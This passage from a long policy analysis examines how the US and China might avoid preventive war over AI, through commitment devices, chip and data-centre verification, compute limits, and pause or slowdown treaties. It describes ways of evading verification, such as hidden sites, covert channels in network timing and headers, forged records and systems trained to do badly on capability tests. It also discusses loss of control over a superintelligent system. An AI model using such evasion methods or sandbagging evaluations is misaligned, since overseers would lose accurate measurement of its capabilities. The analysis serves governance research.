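A rival would also compare a promise of restraint with what the United States was already doing. In another chapter of the collection by Kreps and colleagues, Karl Mueller warns that reputations change slowly and that foreign audiences look for evidence that confirms their suspicions. When words and actions conflict, he expects them to believe the actions. Peter Quaranto notes that in January 2026 the US secretary of war, Pete Hegseth, announced a strategy to "accelerate America's military AI dominance". Even a sincere promise of restraint could sound implausible alongside that strategy.

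### Deposits, shields and automatic penalties

Patell and Guest also sketch three stronger mechanisms, which would require new technology and a major change in political attitudes. They think the United States is very unlikely to accept these mechanisms today, and they are not sure that it should.

In escrow, a third party holds something valuable and returns it only if the owner keeps an agreement. If the United States got its deposit back on a fixed date, it could wait until then to attack. Using computing capacity as the deposit may avoid this problem. The United States could keep many AI chips in a country it did not control and use them remotely as long as it kept its promise. If it attacked, the host could seize or destroy them. Chips may also be better collateral than money, because losing them could weaken the AI systems behind the attack.

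The deposit would have to be very large, and its owner would have to keep replacing chips as they became obsolete. A state strong enough to conquer its rivals might also be able to take the chips back by force. But to keep the host from destroying them, it would have to attack the host and the rival at the same time, which is harder than attacking the rival alone. Choosing a host could be just as difficult. China might not trust an American ally to destroy the chips, and Washington would be unlikely to leave them with a friend of China. A neutral host would have to be willing to defy the world's most powerful state when doing so was most dangerous.

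Active shields are weapons with built-in limits that prevent their use for attack. The engineer Eric Drexler described them in his 1986 book *Engines of Creation*. In one version, a weapon could fire only after detecting aggression by the other side. Electronic locks on nuclear weapons are a partial precedent, but they stop unauthorised people from using a weapon, while an active shield would have to stop the government that owned it.

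The rival would need to be sure that nobody could remove the limits, and that the owner did not have enough ordinary weapons to attack without the shields. The owner might also try to fool the sensors by faking an attack to unlock its weapons, and an enemy might try to hide a real attack to keep them locked. Simple geographical limits would be harder to trick, because the weapon would only have to detect its own location. For example, a missile could disable itself on entering a rival's airspace. But such a missile could not retaliate against the rival's territory either, so geographical limits would suit defensive weapons better than a nuclear deterrent. Even a purely defensive shield can threaten a rival if it protects its owner from retaliation, as Soviet leaders feared Reagan's would.

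Automatic degradation would damage or lock a state's own assets if that state launched a first strike. A simple version would cut the power to important American military data centres as soon as a monitoring system detected an American attack. The 2015 nuclear deal with Iran included a similar automatic penalty. If any participant reported a serious violation, United Nations sanctions would return unless the Security Council voted to keep them lifted. Britain, France and Germany triggered this procedure in August 2025, and the sanctions returned the following month. The comparison is limited because the penalty fell on a much weaker state and depended on other governments to enforce it.

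A rival might trigger the penalty by faking evidence of an American attack, and the harsher the penalty, the more damage a false alarm would do. A manual override would reduce that danger but also give the United States a way to escape the penalty. The United States could also escape it by building new data centres outside the system. Patell and Guest suggest that detecting such construction could also trigger the penalty, though this would create another opportunity for error.

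### How confident the falling state has to be

None of these mechanisms would make a rival certain of its safety, but it may not need to be certain. In the worked example, an attack is worth 0.20 to the falling state, while waiting is worth 0.10 if the rising state hands over everything today, plus whatever the falling state can expect from a future worth 0.90. Suppose that the rising state promises half of the future, or 0.45, and that the falling state gets nothing if the promise fails. Let *q* be the probability that the promise holds. The falling state prefers to wait if

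0.10 + 0.45*q* ≥ 0.20,

which means that it needs to be only about 22% confident.

Patell and Guest's formula gives the same answer. A kept promise is worth 0.55 to the falling state, and compared with that, war leaves it 0.35 worse off and betrayal 0.45 worse off. It should accept a chance of betrayal of up to 0.35/0.45, or about 78%, so it needs only about 22% confidence that the promise will be kept. The required confidence is low mainly because war is worth only 0.10 more than betrayal. It can be much higher under different assumptions.

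| Change to the example | Confidence needed |
|---|---|
| None | 22% |
| The falling state gets only half of today's benefits while it waits | 33% |
| The promise covers a fifth of the future instead of half | 56% |
| Betrayal is worth −0.5 per unit of the future instead of 0, while losing a war today is still worth 0 | 61% |
| War costs 0.1 instead of 0.3 | 67% |
| The breakthrough is only 60% likely | 10% |

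How much a state is promised matters because restraint, as Patell and Guest define it, guarantees only the state's survival. If survival were worth only a fifth of what was at stake, the falling state would need to be 56% confident that the promise would be kept. If survival were worth less than the minimum share of about 11%, even complete confidence would not prevent an attack. A promise of restraint may therefore need to be combined with some sharing of power or benefits.

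Betrayal might also be much worse than losing a war today. A defeated country can sometimes recover, but a state with a permanent advantage could stop its victim from ever recovering. If so, the falling state would need to be 61% confident that the promise would be kept, which is a demanding standard between rivals. A leader who refused to accept any serious risk of permanent subjugation might ignore this calculation, although an attack with an even chance of failure would not be safe either.

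Beijing's confidence would have to stay high enough until the breakthrough, and it could fall quickly in a crisis. Suppose Beijing thought there was a 40% chance that the American government was sincere, but only a 50% chance that a sincere government would stay sincere. Its confidence would be 20%, just below the threshold in the original example. A sunk cost would not help, since it would not change Beijing's view of the government's sincerity.

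Uncertainty about AI makes it easier to offer a promise of restraint that a rival will accept. If the falling state thinks the breakthrough is 60% likely, it needs to be only about 10% confident in the promise. Patell and Guest point out that a real adversary may doubt that AI can bring a decisive advantage, that the United States will get one, and that it would use one for conquest. If the adversary put each of these at 50% and treated them as independent, it would put the chance of conquest at 12.5%. It might also expect to catch up eventually, so the promise would have to last only until then. Patell and Guest's case for restraint is much stronger under these conditions than when a rival is sure that it faces an aggressive state with an unstoppable lead.

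### Restraint and resilience

A government could also reduce the temptation to attack without relying so heavily on its rival's trust. In *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence*, RAND's Michael Mazarr proposes a "Resilient Equilibrium" as an alternative to threats of sabotage. The United States and China would formally promise not to attack each other's AI development, and the United States would avoid using new AI capabilities in ways that suggested it meant to subjugate others. It would also improve its intelligence on foreign AI, keep investing to avoid falling far behind, and make its society and AI industry harder to disrupt.

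Unlike the promise in *Demonstrating Restraint*, this one comes from both the state that might exploit its lead and the state that might attack out of fear. Mazarr admits that there is too little trust for pledges to solve the problem. In the worked example, attacking would still be worth 0.20 and waiting 0.10 after a pledge not to attack, but resilience could change those values. With the cost of war at 0.3, the falling state attacks only if its chance of winning is above 40%, so better defences that cut its chance from 50% to 35% would keep the peace even if that state trusted nobody. Mazarr compares this to the Cold War, when neither side could expect to escape retaliation.

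His plan assumes that AI will advance through many small steps, faster in some fields than in others, so that neither country suddenly gains an overall advantage. He recognises that leaders may believe otherwise, and thinks that a single, obvious threshold on the way to superintelligence could change the calculation. That is a serious limitation in a fast AI transition. Continued investment on both sides could also look much like the race that the promises are meant to calm.

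Frelinger and Mueller (2026), in *The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability*, put even more weight on resilience. They want the United States to protect its AI industry and develop ways to counter an adversary's AI-enabled forces, whoever reaches AGI first. They do not aim to win the race or slow it. Their strategy would help protect the United States from an attack, but it would do little to convince China that it was safe from the United States.

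In *AI and Grand Strategy*, a 2026 paper from the Washington think tank CSIS, Erica Lonergan and Benjamin Jensen use "restraint" to mean a foreign policy with fewer military commitments and more attention to the domestic economy. They do not propose any promise about the use of superintelligence. Their policy could still help build the peaceful reputation that such a promise would need, and they note that it conflicts with the overseas raids and threats to seize land in the first year of Donald Trump's second term. But they also favour light regulation and heavy investment in AI, which could increase the American lead and make a frightened rival more anxious.

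Reassurance and resilience can also work against each other. A state is easier to trust if others can punish it for breaking its word, and Mueller observes that no state can maximise both its protection and its vulnerability. He thinks the conflict is often manageable, because protecting a data centre adds little to a state's power to attack. But a rival that was relying on being able to sabotage that data centre might still think the new defences take away its last means of enforcing the promise.

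## Verifying an AI agreement

A government that promises restraint, shares computing power or joins a common project also has to show that it isn't secretly doing something else. Verification is how one party checks that another is keeping an agreement. It most directly addresses private information as a cause of war, since a state can't settle a rival's doubts about its AI programme just by describing it. Verification can also ease commitment problems if it exposes cheating while the other side can still respond.

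Most proposals concentrate on chips, which inspectors can count more easily than algorithms or data. In *Verifying International Agreements on AI*, Baker, Kulp and colleagues (2025) write that inspectors would have to establish that declared data centres do only what the agreement allows and that there are no large undeclared ones. At declared sites, inspectors would need to confirm that the state ran the computations it reported, that these followed the rules, and that the chips ran nothing else. Close monitoring of declared sites achieves little if the state can easily build a secret one and cheat there.

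Baker and colleagues designed their scheme for projects that use thousands of advanced chips for several months. A small group running a copy of a dangerous system could stay below that scale.

| Layer | What it can detect | What it can miss | Readiness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chip production and sales records | Chips missing from their declared location | Old, smuggled or secretly made chips | Governments could start with new chips now |
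| Power use and satellite images | Large data centres | Small, scattered or disguised sites | Available now |
| On-site inspection | Extra chips, hidden rooms, tampering | What the chips are computing | Long used in nuclear agreements |
| Network and workload monitoring | False or incomplete reports of computations | Small violations and undeclared sites | Mostly designs, with little testing so far |
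| Guarantees built into chips | Forbidden computations, which some designs would also block | Chips with weak protection or none | Basic features exist; secure versions would take years |
| Whistleblowers and intelligence | Any kind of violation | Small, loyal teams | Available now, but of unknown reliability |

### Finding hidden chips

A register could record the location of every advanced chip from manufacture to destruction. Inspectors would then ask the owner to produce a random sample of them. If a state secretly moved 10,000 of its million registered chips, a sample of 500 would have a better than 99% chance of including at least one missing chip.

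But sampling works only for chips on the register. Baker and colleagues cite an estimate that Nvidia alone shipped nearly 4 million data-centre chips in 2023, and inspectors would have to trace chips like these after they had shipped. A state with its own factories could also leave some of the chips they make off the register, so inspectors would need access to the factories. Ordinary graphics cards are another gap, because the most powerful ones are nearly as capable as specialised AI chips, as Harack, Trager and colleagues (2025) note in *Verification for International AI Governance*.

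Large data centres are hard to conceal because they need so much electricity and cooling. An Nvidia H100, a leading AI chip of 2023, uses roughly 1.4 kilowatts, including its share of the server and cooling. A site with 100,000 of them would draw about 140 megawatts, as much as a small city. A site with 10,000 would draw 14 megawatts and could be mistaken for a factory. Satellites would also struggle to find a data centre that was underground or underwater, or a project that spread its training over many small sites. But hiding a site may create other risks for the cheater. For example, few companies know how to build underwater data centres, and their employees might reveal the project.

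Power readings can also roughly indicate whether a declared site is training AI or running finished systems. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) says that readings for a whole site would be useless if the site also did other power-intensive computing. It recommends separate buildings for AI, which it estimates states could arrange within one to two years.

On-site inspectors can count chips, trace cables and look for signs of tampering. The IAEA already compares nuclear facilities with their declared designs, including during construction, to find any hidden rooms or pipes, and it leaves tamper-evident cameras behind. *Mapping IAEA Verification Tools to International AI Governance* (Krawec 2026) examines how each of these tools could apply to AI. The tools are better suited to checking physical equipment than how it is used, because an inspector standing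 next to a chip cannot tell what it is computing.

Inspectors also have to know where to go. The draft treaty in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, by Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, would ban groups of more than 16 H100 chips, or their equivalent, outside monitored sites. Sixteen H100s cost about $500,000 in 2025 and fit in two servers. Because groups this small are hard to find, the draft combines inspections with supply-chain records, power data, intelligence and tips from insiders.

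### Checking computations without revealing them

Inspectors could find out what a declared data centre is doing by attaching network taps, devices that copy the data passing between its chips. Handing those copies to a rival would reveal trade and military secrets, so the proposed designs use a hash, a short code computed from the data. Anyone with the original data can recompute the hash, and altering the data would change the hash, but the hash doesn't reveal the data.

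A check would then have several steps:

1. The taps record the traffic and give the inspecting state only the hashes. The data centre's owner keeps the data.
2. The inspecting state later picks some hashes at random and asks for the data behind them.
3. The owner puts that data into a separate data centre that both states have helped to build and secure, with no outside connection.
4. Computers there confirm that the data matches the hashes, rerun part of the work to see whether the reported results were genuine, and test whether it followed the rules.
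5. Only a short answer comes out, such as "pass" or "fail".

The owner commits to the hashes before learning which records the other side will check, so it can't alter incriminating records without being detected. Power meters provide another check. If the site used much more electricity than the declared work should have needed, the chips may also have been doing undeclared work.

Several problems with verification remain unsolved. An owner might forge records that seem to reproduce correctly when inspectors rerun the computation. Inspectors can't use encrypted traffic unless the owner shares the key. Tapping all the traffic between chips would require redesigned hardware, and precise monitoring might require a device for every chip, or millions in total. Using one sensor per rack would be cheaper but would leave more room for undeclared work.

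A cheating owner might also run secret work and smuggle the results out through the monitored cables by hiding them in the timing of signals or in the headers of network messages. *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster IO* (2026) describes a gateway meant to erase such hidden channels. It relies on passive splitters in the optical fibre and needs no processor that both sides trust, but nobody had built a demonstration device when the paper appeared in April. Either side might also tamper with the taps, for example to turn them into spying devices. *A System Overview for Near-Term, Low-Trust AI Compute Verification*, a working paper by Cankaya from June 2026, proposes that several devices from different suppliers repeat each calculation and compare results. Cankaya's targets are to add the system to existing data centres within weeks or months, for less than 10% of the cost of the hardware and ideally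 less than 1%.

The UK AI Security Institute worked with Anthropic and the nonprofit OpenMined on a pilot that ran safety tests without exposing confidential material. *AI Verification* (Harack, 2026) uses the pilot to argue that governments can check AI without seeing its secrets. Amodo's *AI Verification is needed for the US & China to pace AI development* argues that verification tools could let the two countries pace automated AI development without relying on trust alone. Lucid Computing's *Building an adversarial testbed for AI verification in Europe* describes plans to test which combinations of evidence survive deliberate attacks, and at what cost. Amodo and Lucid Computing both develop verification technology. The pilot also involved willing partners, and it would be much harder to inspect a national network of data centres whose owner is trying to cheat.

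Simpler claims may be provable sooner. Participants in the *AViD Workshop 2026* thought current methods could show which version of a model was running, and Anthropic has committed to building a prototype. Such a check would help a customer confirm that the model in use was the one outside experts had tested, but it wouldn't rule out other models running elsewhere.

Harack and colleagues judged that states could not yet verify compliance with rules on data-centre computations in 2025, but could probably do so after five years of serious effort. By their most hopeful estimate, external devices might take only months to design and install. If a government waits until a crisis to start work on these devices, the AI transition could still happen before they are ready.

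### Guarantees built into chips

Chips could help verify how they are used. In the talk *Hardware-Enabled Verifiability as a Data Center Security Property*, Onni Aarne points out that existing chips can already prove that they are genuine and have the latest security updates. Some also offer confidential computing, which protects data while the chip is using it and lets outsiders verify what code is running. With further development, chips could issue a signed certificate for every computation, or block any computation the agreement forbade.

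Built-in features give the most detailed view of a chip's work, but they require the most trust in its manufacturer. Baker and colleagues report that such features have a poor security record. In 2020, researchers including a graduate student with a laptop broke a highly certified Intel security module. Many hardware flaws can't be fixed after production, and replacing 4 million chips at $30,000 each would cost $120 billion. Harack and colleagues add that inspectors can't examine an advanced chip's full structure without destroying it. These problems make a government unlikely to rely on a rival's chips.

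A flexible hardware-enabled guarantee, or FlexHEG, moves much of the verification to a secure device next to the AI chip. The device checks what the chip does against rules that the parties can update, and it can block anything that breaks them. In *International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (2025), Aarne and James Petrie suggest that such devices could support a balance of power between states.

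One way to do this would be to give two states equal allowances of training compute. The devices would count operations and stop training when a state used up its allowance, and raising either allowance would need digital signatures from both governments. This would create the mutual veto that seems necessary given Fearon's analysis of bargaining over power. A state that feared falling behind would have less reason to attack, because its rival could not suddenly train on ten times as much compute without its consent.

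Equal compute does not guarantee equal capabilities, however. If one state found algorithms three times as efficient, it would have the equivalent of a 3 to 1 advantage in compute. To keep capabilities equal, the states would therefore also have to share algorithms, or test each side's best systems and adjust compute allowances based on the results. But a state might hide its best system or train it to do badly on the tests.

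The locks also create a danger, because a rival that could withhold its signature might use that power to damage the other state's economy. Baker and colleagues suggest letting the rival see every licence but not refuse any. This would remove the threat but also the veto, leaving only early warning. And since each state would have the chips on its own territory, parity would last only as long as the devices resisted attempts to break them.

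### Whistleblowers and intelligence

Large AI projects involve many people who could reveal a violation. OpenAI listed 287 contributors to GPT-4, and Google DeepMind listed 1,254 for Gemini, without counting everyone who built or maintained the data centres. An agreement could give employees regular private meetings with inspectors, and reward and protect those who report violations. Inspectors could also interview staff and look for inconsistencies in their answers.

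This would take less preparation than any new hardware, and it could expose attempts to defeat the other layers, such as a secret change to a chip's design. But a government could confine the forbidden work to a few loyal people and watch them closely. As AI takes over more of the research, fewer people may also know about a project, while its military importance grows.

Intelligence agencies can look for violations without the other state's cooperation. The IAEA has often learned of nuclear violations from national intelligence agencies rather than through its own work. In an agreement between the United States and China, smaller countries might rely on each power to watch the other. Intelligence findings would be harder to share, though, because showing the evidence might reveal how an agency got it.

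### How reliable detection has to be

Verification doesn't have to catch every violation in order to deter cheating. Cankaya borrows an idea from cryptography, that a cheater who needs to stay hidden will hold back if the risk of exposure outweighs the expected gain. Suppose successful cheating is worth *G*, getting caught costs *L*, and the chance of detection is *d*. Cheating pays only if

(1 − *d*)*G* > *dL*.

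If *G* and *L* are both 50, a detection rate above 50% is enough to deter cheating. If cheating could bring a decisive advantage, raising *G* to 200, the rate has to exceed 80%. It also matters when cheating is detected, because a state that already has the advantage may have little to fear from exposure.

Several imperfect layers of verification can be reliable together. If each of three layers has a 40% chance of catching a violation and they work independently, the chance that at least one catches it is 78%. In practice, they may fail together. A secret site full of unregistered chips would escape the sales records, the network taps and the on-site inspectors, so satellites, whistleblowers and spies are more important than one would expect from their individual reliability.

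False alarms are another problem. Cankaya expects his system to screen millions of workloads a day. If it checked one million a day and wrongly flagged one in 100,000, it would produce ten false alarms daily. Ignoring them would let a cheater dismiss any suspicious result as another false alarm, but treating each one as a violation would soon destroy the agreement. Baker and colleagues suggest responding in stages, starting with a request for clarification and moving on to a focused investigation, more intrusive checks and finally a temporary shutdown of the suspect data centre. The parties would need to agree on these stages in advance.

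### When inspection helps an attacker

Inspectors who can see enough to detect cheating may also see enough to help their government win a war. In *Why Arms Control Is So Rare* (2020), the political scientists Andrew Coe and Jane Vaynman argue that this dilemma is the main obstacle to arms control. One of their cases is Iraq after the 1991 Gulf War, where American intelligence used United Nations inspections to eavesdrop on Saddam Hussein's security services. His fear of inspectors was therefore at least partly justified.

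The worked example shows how inspection could backfire. A state with an even chance of winning a war attacks if it thinks its rival's breakthrough is more than about 44% likely. Suppose an inspection lowers its estimate from 60% to 30%. The state should now keep the peace. But if it also learns from the inspection where to strike, and this raises its chance of winning to 60%, the threshold falls to about 26% and the state attacks anyway.

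In another chapter of the collection by Kreps and colleagues, Vaynman and Tristan Volpe place AI in a "dead zone" for arms control. Civilian and military uses look almost identical, and AI is spreading through both economies and armed forces. Inspectors would therefore have to examine software and data that could reveal much else about a country. Nuclear inspections were easier to accept because nuclear facilities are relatively separate, so a rival visiting a power plant learns little about the host's tanks or aircraft. For this reason, Vaynman and Volpe consider an "IAEA for AI" fundamentally flawed.

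Harack and colleagues acknowledge the same dilemma but think technology can ease it. If an inspecting state receives only hashes and short answers, it doesn't have to see any algorithms or training data. Vaynman and Volpe's claim that the security risks of openness inevitably outweigh its benefits is therefore too strong for data centres, provided the privacy methods survive attack by a capable intelligence service. Their claim is more convincing for weapons. Even after five years of effort, Harack and colleagues expect only limited verification of AI in military devices, because the devices move around and armies will not want outsiders near them.

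An attacker could use a register of data centres as a list of targets, and hashes can't conceal the buildings. The United States and the Soviet Union faced a similar risk and still told each other where they based nuclear weapons, but those weapons were part of a force that could retaliate. States could reduce the danger by keeping AI sites away from military bases, so that inspectors would see less of the bases. Harack and colleagues also suggest research into data centres that are inspected but housed in shipping containers, so that armed forces could move them to undisclosed places.

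Vaynman and Volpe want a "cartel" of leading states and companies to keep military systems recognisable, rather than control AI itself. Members might require special chips, separate networks or digital watermarks for military AI. States have created such differences before. Long-range missiles and space rockets had similar launch sites in the 1960s, until the superpowers put their missiles in underground silos and kept building space rockets for use above ground. Companies might join to protect their sales, just as American chemical firms supported the Chemical Weapons Convention when exclusion could have cost them $600 million a year.

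A watermark can show that a system is military, but a cheater would leave it off, so inspectors would again have to look inside supposedly civilian systems. Vaynman and Volpe also say their proposal depends on no state being able to keep a secret advantage for long and on cheating bringing only a limited gain. A race towards a decisive strategic advantage would violate both conditions. The cartel might help with ordinary military competition, but it offers much less protection against the preventive wars that a fast AI transition could cause.

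### How algorithmic progress erodes compute limits

Better algorithms let developers get the same capability from less computing power, so a compute limit that works today gradually stops working. Anson Ho and colleagues (2024) estimated in *Algorithmic progress in language models* that the compute needed for a given level of performance halved about every eight months between 2012 and 2023. Their range was 5 to 14 months, or a yearly gain of 1.8 to 5.3 times. In January 2025 Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, guessed that the yearly gain had reached about four times.

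Suppose the gain is threefold each year. A task that takes 9,000 chips today will then take 3,000 of the same chips in one year and 1,000 in two.

| Yearly efficiency gain | Compute needed after two years | Chips needed, if the task takes 9,000 today |
|---|---|---|
| 1.8 times | About 1/3 | About 2,750 |
| 3 times | 1/9 | 1,000 |
| 5.3 times | 1/28 | About 320 |
| 9 times | 1/81 | About 110 |

The last row shows the result if threefold progress took six months instead of a year, or ninefold a year. METR's estimate that Anthropic's overall progress had roughly doubled suggests this is a real possibility if AI speeds up research on algorithms. The task would fit on 16 chips in just under six years at the threefold rate and in just under three at the ninefold rate. Better chips would shorten both periods.

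Each reduction in the compute needed for a given capability weakens almost every layer of verification. A site with 1,000 chips needs about 1.4 megawatts, which a large office building could supply, and far fewer people have to know about it than about a larger site. Governments could lower the permitted amount of compute every year, but inspectors would then have to watch more and more ordinary users. Scher and colleagues would therefore also restrict some research on algorithms. This restriction is harder to check because an idea or a few pages of code leaves much less physical evidence than a data centre. Baker and colleagues doubt that states can hold back any fixed capability indefinitely. They see verification as a way to watch the most advanced systems while governments prepare defences against capabilities that will eventually spread.

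How much this matters for war depends on the agreement. If AI development continues openly at a controlled pace, a secret project with one ninth of the compute may only match what legal projects could do two years earlier, which is unlikely to give the cheater a decisive advantage. If the agreement freezes development, the same secret project could overtake everyone who complies. A freeze therefore needs inspectors who can find smaller and smaller sites every year. An agreement to keep two states roughly level can work despite some hidden computing, as long as neither has a large algorithmic discovery that the other lacks.

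## Slowing the race or threatening sabotage

If inspectors can watch the largest data centres, states can agree to develop AI more slowly, or to stop short of superintelligence. Such an agreement would reduce the fear that motivates preventive war, because a state has less reason to attack early if no rival is about to gain a decisive strategic advantage. Slowing down could help even if the balance of power eventually shifted just as far, because a gradual shift is less likely to cause war than a sudden one. States might also restrain each other without an agreement, by threatening to disable a project that seemed close to success.

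### Why racing may defeat itself

People who want the United States to race usually assume that superintelligence would let its owner defeat any rival. Katzke and Futerman grant this assumption and argue that racing would therefore invite an attack. They think the same assumption makes winning dangerous, because an AI system that could overpower every army in the world could also overpower the state that built it if its developers lost control. Superintelligence would bring a decisive lead only if it improved very quickly, since rivals would otherwise keep up or step in. At that speed, methods that control one system may fail on a far more capable one a few months later, so the developers would have little time to prevent a loss of control.

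A system that obeyed its operators would still be dangerous. The company, project leader or officials in charge would have a decisive advantage over other Americans and foreign rivals, which would make a coup much easier. Racing would increase this risk, since the work would have to be fast, secret and largely free of public oversight. Supporters of an American lead can't easily dismiss this objection, because they often defend that lead as a way to protect democracy. Secrecy also creates a problem abroad, since the United States gains little by racing if China can steal the research, but keeping it from China gives China more reason to attack.

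Katzke and Futerman compare the choice between racing and holding back to a trust dilemma, a game in which each player wants to cooperate as long as the other does. In their example, each state gets 10 if both hold back and 1 if both race. If only one races, it gets 2 and its rival gets 0. Racing alone is therefore worse than mutual restraint but better than being the only one to hold back. In a prisoner's dilemma, racing would be the better choice whatever the other side did.

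With these payoffs, a state should hold back if it is at least 11% confident that its rival will. If racing alone were worth 8, it would need to be 33% confident, and if racing alone were worth more than 10, no amount of confidence would be enough. The argument depends on whether a government believes it could win the race and still regret it. A government that trusted its engineers and did not fear an attack might not believe this.

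Katzke and Futerman also give an example in which developing superintelligence is rational. Suppose American leaders think there is a 10% chance of losing control of their own system, and a 20% chance that China will build superintelligence if they don't. If they consider the two outcomes equally disastrous, they will go ahead. They would hold back only if an agreement cut the chance of China building it below 10%.

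The paper suggests that such an agreement would need little enforcement, because no rational state would want to break it. That is too optimistic, since it requires every government to agree on the dangers. The paper is more convincing when it argues that a ban on superintelligence would be easier to inspect than limits on AI in general, because a state could keep the huge data centres involved separate from its other computing.

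### When a moratorium serves a state's own interest

Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues (2026), in *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?*, calculate how bad a catastrophe would have to be before self-interested states preferred to pause. In their model, two states each choose to race or to pause. Winning safely is worth 1, and losing safely is worth 1 − *W*, where *W* is the winner's advantage. If the winner loses control of its system, both states suffer a loss of *C*. A state's expected payoff is

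P(win) · [*s* − (1 − *s*)*C*] + P(lose) · [*r*(1 − *W*) − (1 − *r*)*C*],

where *s* is the chance that the state's own system would be safe and *r* is the chance that its rival's would be. The chance is 100% for a state that pauses and 85% for one that races, a figure based on surveys of AI researchers.

If two equally capable states are in a race where the winner takes everything (*W* = 1), a state that races while the other pauses wins about 82% of the time. Racing while the other pauses is worth about 0.69 − 0.12*C*, and pausing together is worth 0.5 to each state. Each state therefore prefers to pause if the other does, provided *C* is above about 1.6. If the other state is racing, pausing makes sense only when *C* is above about 8.9. Between those values, the states could settle into either a joint pause or a race, depending on what each expects the other to do.

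The same formulas give the result under other assumptions. The paper's measure of technological uncertainty, *σ*, determines how much a head start helps a state win.

| Assumptions, for two equal states | Harm needed for a joint pause to hold | Harm needed to pause while the rival races |
|---|---|---|
| *W* = 1, *σ* = 0.1, racing carries a 15% risk | 1.6 | 8.9 |
| The loser keeps something (*W* = 0.7) | 0.8 | 5.9 |
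| A head start matters less (*σ* = 0.2) | 0.8 | 2.2 |
| Racing carries only a 5% risk | 2.9 | 5.2 |

Sharing power would reduce the winner's advantage, so it would also make a joint pause easier to reach. Governments are less likely to agree to a pause if they think racing is fairly safe.

Unequal states may behave differently. Suppose the leader would win 88% of the time if both followed the same policy. When the harm is between about 1.4 and 3.6, the leader pauses but the laggard races, because racing raises its chance of winning from 12% to 38%. Opponents of a pause often predict this outcome. When the harm exceeds 3.6, the laggard also pauses.

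If catastrophe means human extinction, these thresholds look low. But a "pause" in the model is a slower race with no risk of catastrophe, and one state still wins it, leaving the loser with nothing when *W* = 1. The model also leaves out war, so it cannot show that a moratorium would calm a state that feared domination.

Roussel and colleagues argue that governments are coming to see uncontrolled AI as more harmful. They cite a poll in which 64% of Americans opposed developing superintelligence until it is demonstrably safe, and point to the AI safety institutes that governments began to create in November 2023. Most of this evidence comes from Western countries and predates 2025, so we can infer little from it about what leaders in Beijing or Washington believe now. The paper is also a preprint that has not been peer-reviewed, and two of its authors work for the Future of Life Institute,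 which campaigns for a ban on superintelligence.

### Stopping short of superintelligence

Scher and colleagues at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit that studies catastrophic risks from AI, have drafted an agreement that would ban training runs of more than 10²⁴ floating-point operations (FLOP), the basic arithmetic steps that chips perform. Developers would need approval for runs between 10²² and 10²⁴ FLOP, but not for smaller ones. *A Tentative Draft of a Treaty, with Annotations*, a related text from If Anyone Builds It, would cap further training of an existing model at 10²³ FLOP.

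Developers have already exceeded these limits. Training the Chinese model DeepSeek-R1 took about four times as much computation as the draft would allow. Scher and colleagues set the limits low because nobody knows how much training would produce a dangerous system. The draft leaves groups of up to 16 H100 chips unmonitored. A group of 16 running at full speed would need two years to reach the banned level, but only about a week to reach the level where developers need approval, so developers could easily hide small violations.

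The ban would have to be global. Scher and colleagues estimate that if the United States stopped alone, a Chinese company would catch up in around six months. If China stopped too, the next closest developer would probably need a couple of years. They want the halt to last until researchers have a long record of solving alignment problems (getting AI systems to pursue the goals people intend), which could take decades.

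The United States and China would initially run the agreement through an executive council. *If Anyone Builds It* proposes a council of 15 states instead, including the five permanent members of the United Nations Security Council, with most decisions made by majority vote. Either superpower could then lose a vote on how much AI training to allow, which neither is likely to accept.

Scher and colleagues admit that their agreement would give up America's lead, delay useful technology and risk exposing sensitive information. They also recognise that neither country was in mid-2025 worried enough to accept it. For a state that fears falling behind, though, the loss of the American lead is one of the agreement's main attractions.

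### A slower route to the same technology

The AI Futures Project, a nonprofit headed by the former OpenAI researcher Daniel Kokotajlo, wants a slowdown rather than a halt. Axios' *First look* (2026) reported in July on its scenario *AI 2040: Plan A*, which would delay superintelligence to 2040. AI Futures Project's *ai 2040 plan a* explains that superintelligence would otherwise have arrived in 2030 in the scenario, and that the plan is a recommendation and not a prediction. It has several stages:

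1. The United States and China declare their computing capacity and temporarily stop all new training runs.
2. After long negotiations, training resumes in data centres that both governments can audit. Developers publish their research methods but keep the model weights private.
3. From the early 2030s, the two governments raise a shared ceiling on AI capabilities together.
4. In the mid-2030s they stop at systems as capable as the best human experts, and use these to work on alignment.
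5. They allow superintelligence only when they are confident that it would be safe.

MIRI's draft sets its limit in FLOP, while Plan A limits what AI systems can do. MIRI would also ban research that leads towards superintelligence, whereas Plan A would publish it so that outsiders could spot dangerous practices and other companies and countries could catch up.

According to Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing Plan A* (2026), whose author helped write the scenario, China would agree partly because an enforced tie is better than a race it is losing. The AI Futures Project estimates that governments could find 98.5% of existing chips, and that a secret project using the rest would need more than a decade to gain a decisive advantage. That estimate is one reason the plan does not stop AI progress indefinitely. Another is that treaties often collapse, as the START agreements between Washington and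 Moscow did after limiting nuclear weapons for about thirty years.

*a short summary of ai 2040 plan a* quotes the scenario's advice on choosing between a slowdown and a full stop. A full stop is better if the treaty is likely to last and more capable systems would add danger without helping much with safety. A slowdown is better if the treaty is fragile and those systems would be both safe and useful for research. MIRI is much more pessimistic about the second possibility, because early systems might not be good enough to solve alignment and might not be under control.

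Even the slow scenario is very fast by historical standards. Countries limit their economies to doubling once a year, and only 8% of Americans have paid jobs by 2036–37. Small differences in growth could then shift the balance of power again. Astral Codex Ten calculates that if the American economy grew by 150% a year and China's by 100%, the American economy would grow about nine times as much over ten years. The plan would therefore confine AI-driven growth to special economic zones that all parties monitor. Without some such limit, a treaty on AI could remove one cause of preventive war but leave uneven economic growth as another.

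The plan's critics focus on the bargain itself. Friedman argues in *AI 2040 Mistakes Technical Legibility for Political Feasibility* that the terms most attractive to Beijing, such as access to algorithms and time to catch up, are the ones Washington is most likely to refuse. A deal that preserved a decisive American lead would look to Beijing like containment. The post *AI 2040: Is it Actually a Deal?* objects that the plan has no procedures for making decisions. For example, American officials might think it safe to raise the ceiling when Chinese officials did not, and each side might suspect the other of delaying for military reasons.

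In *AI 2027’s author returns with a plan to change the ending*, an interview published by Rodriguez and Cox (2026), Kokotajlo’s team puts the chance that governments adopt something like the plan at 5–20%. Kokotajlo also sees about a 15% chance of total catastrophe even if they adopt it.

### What happens when a pause ends

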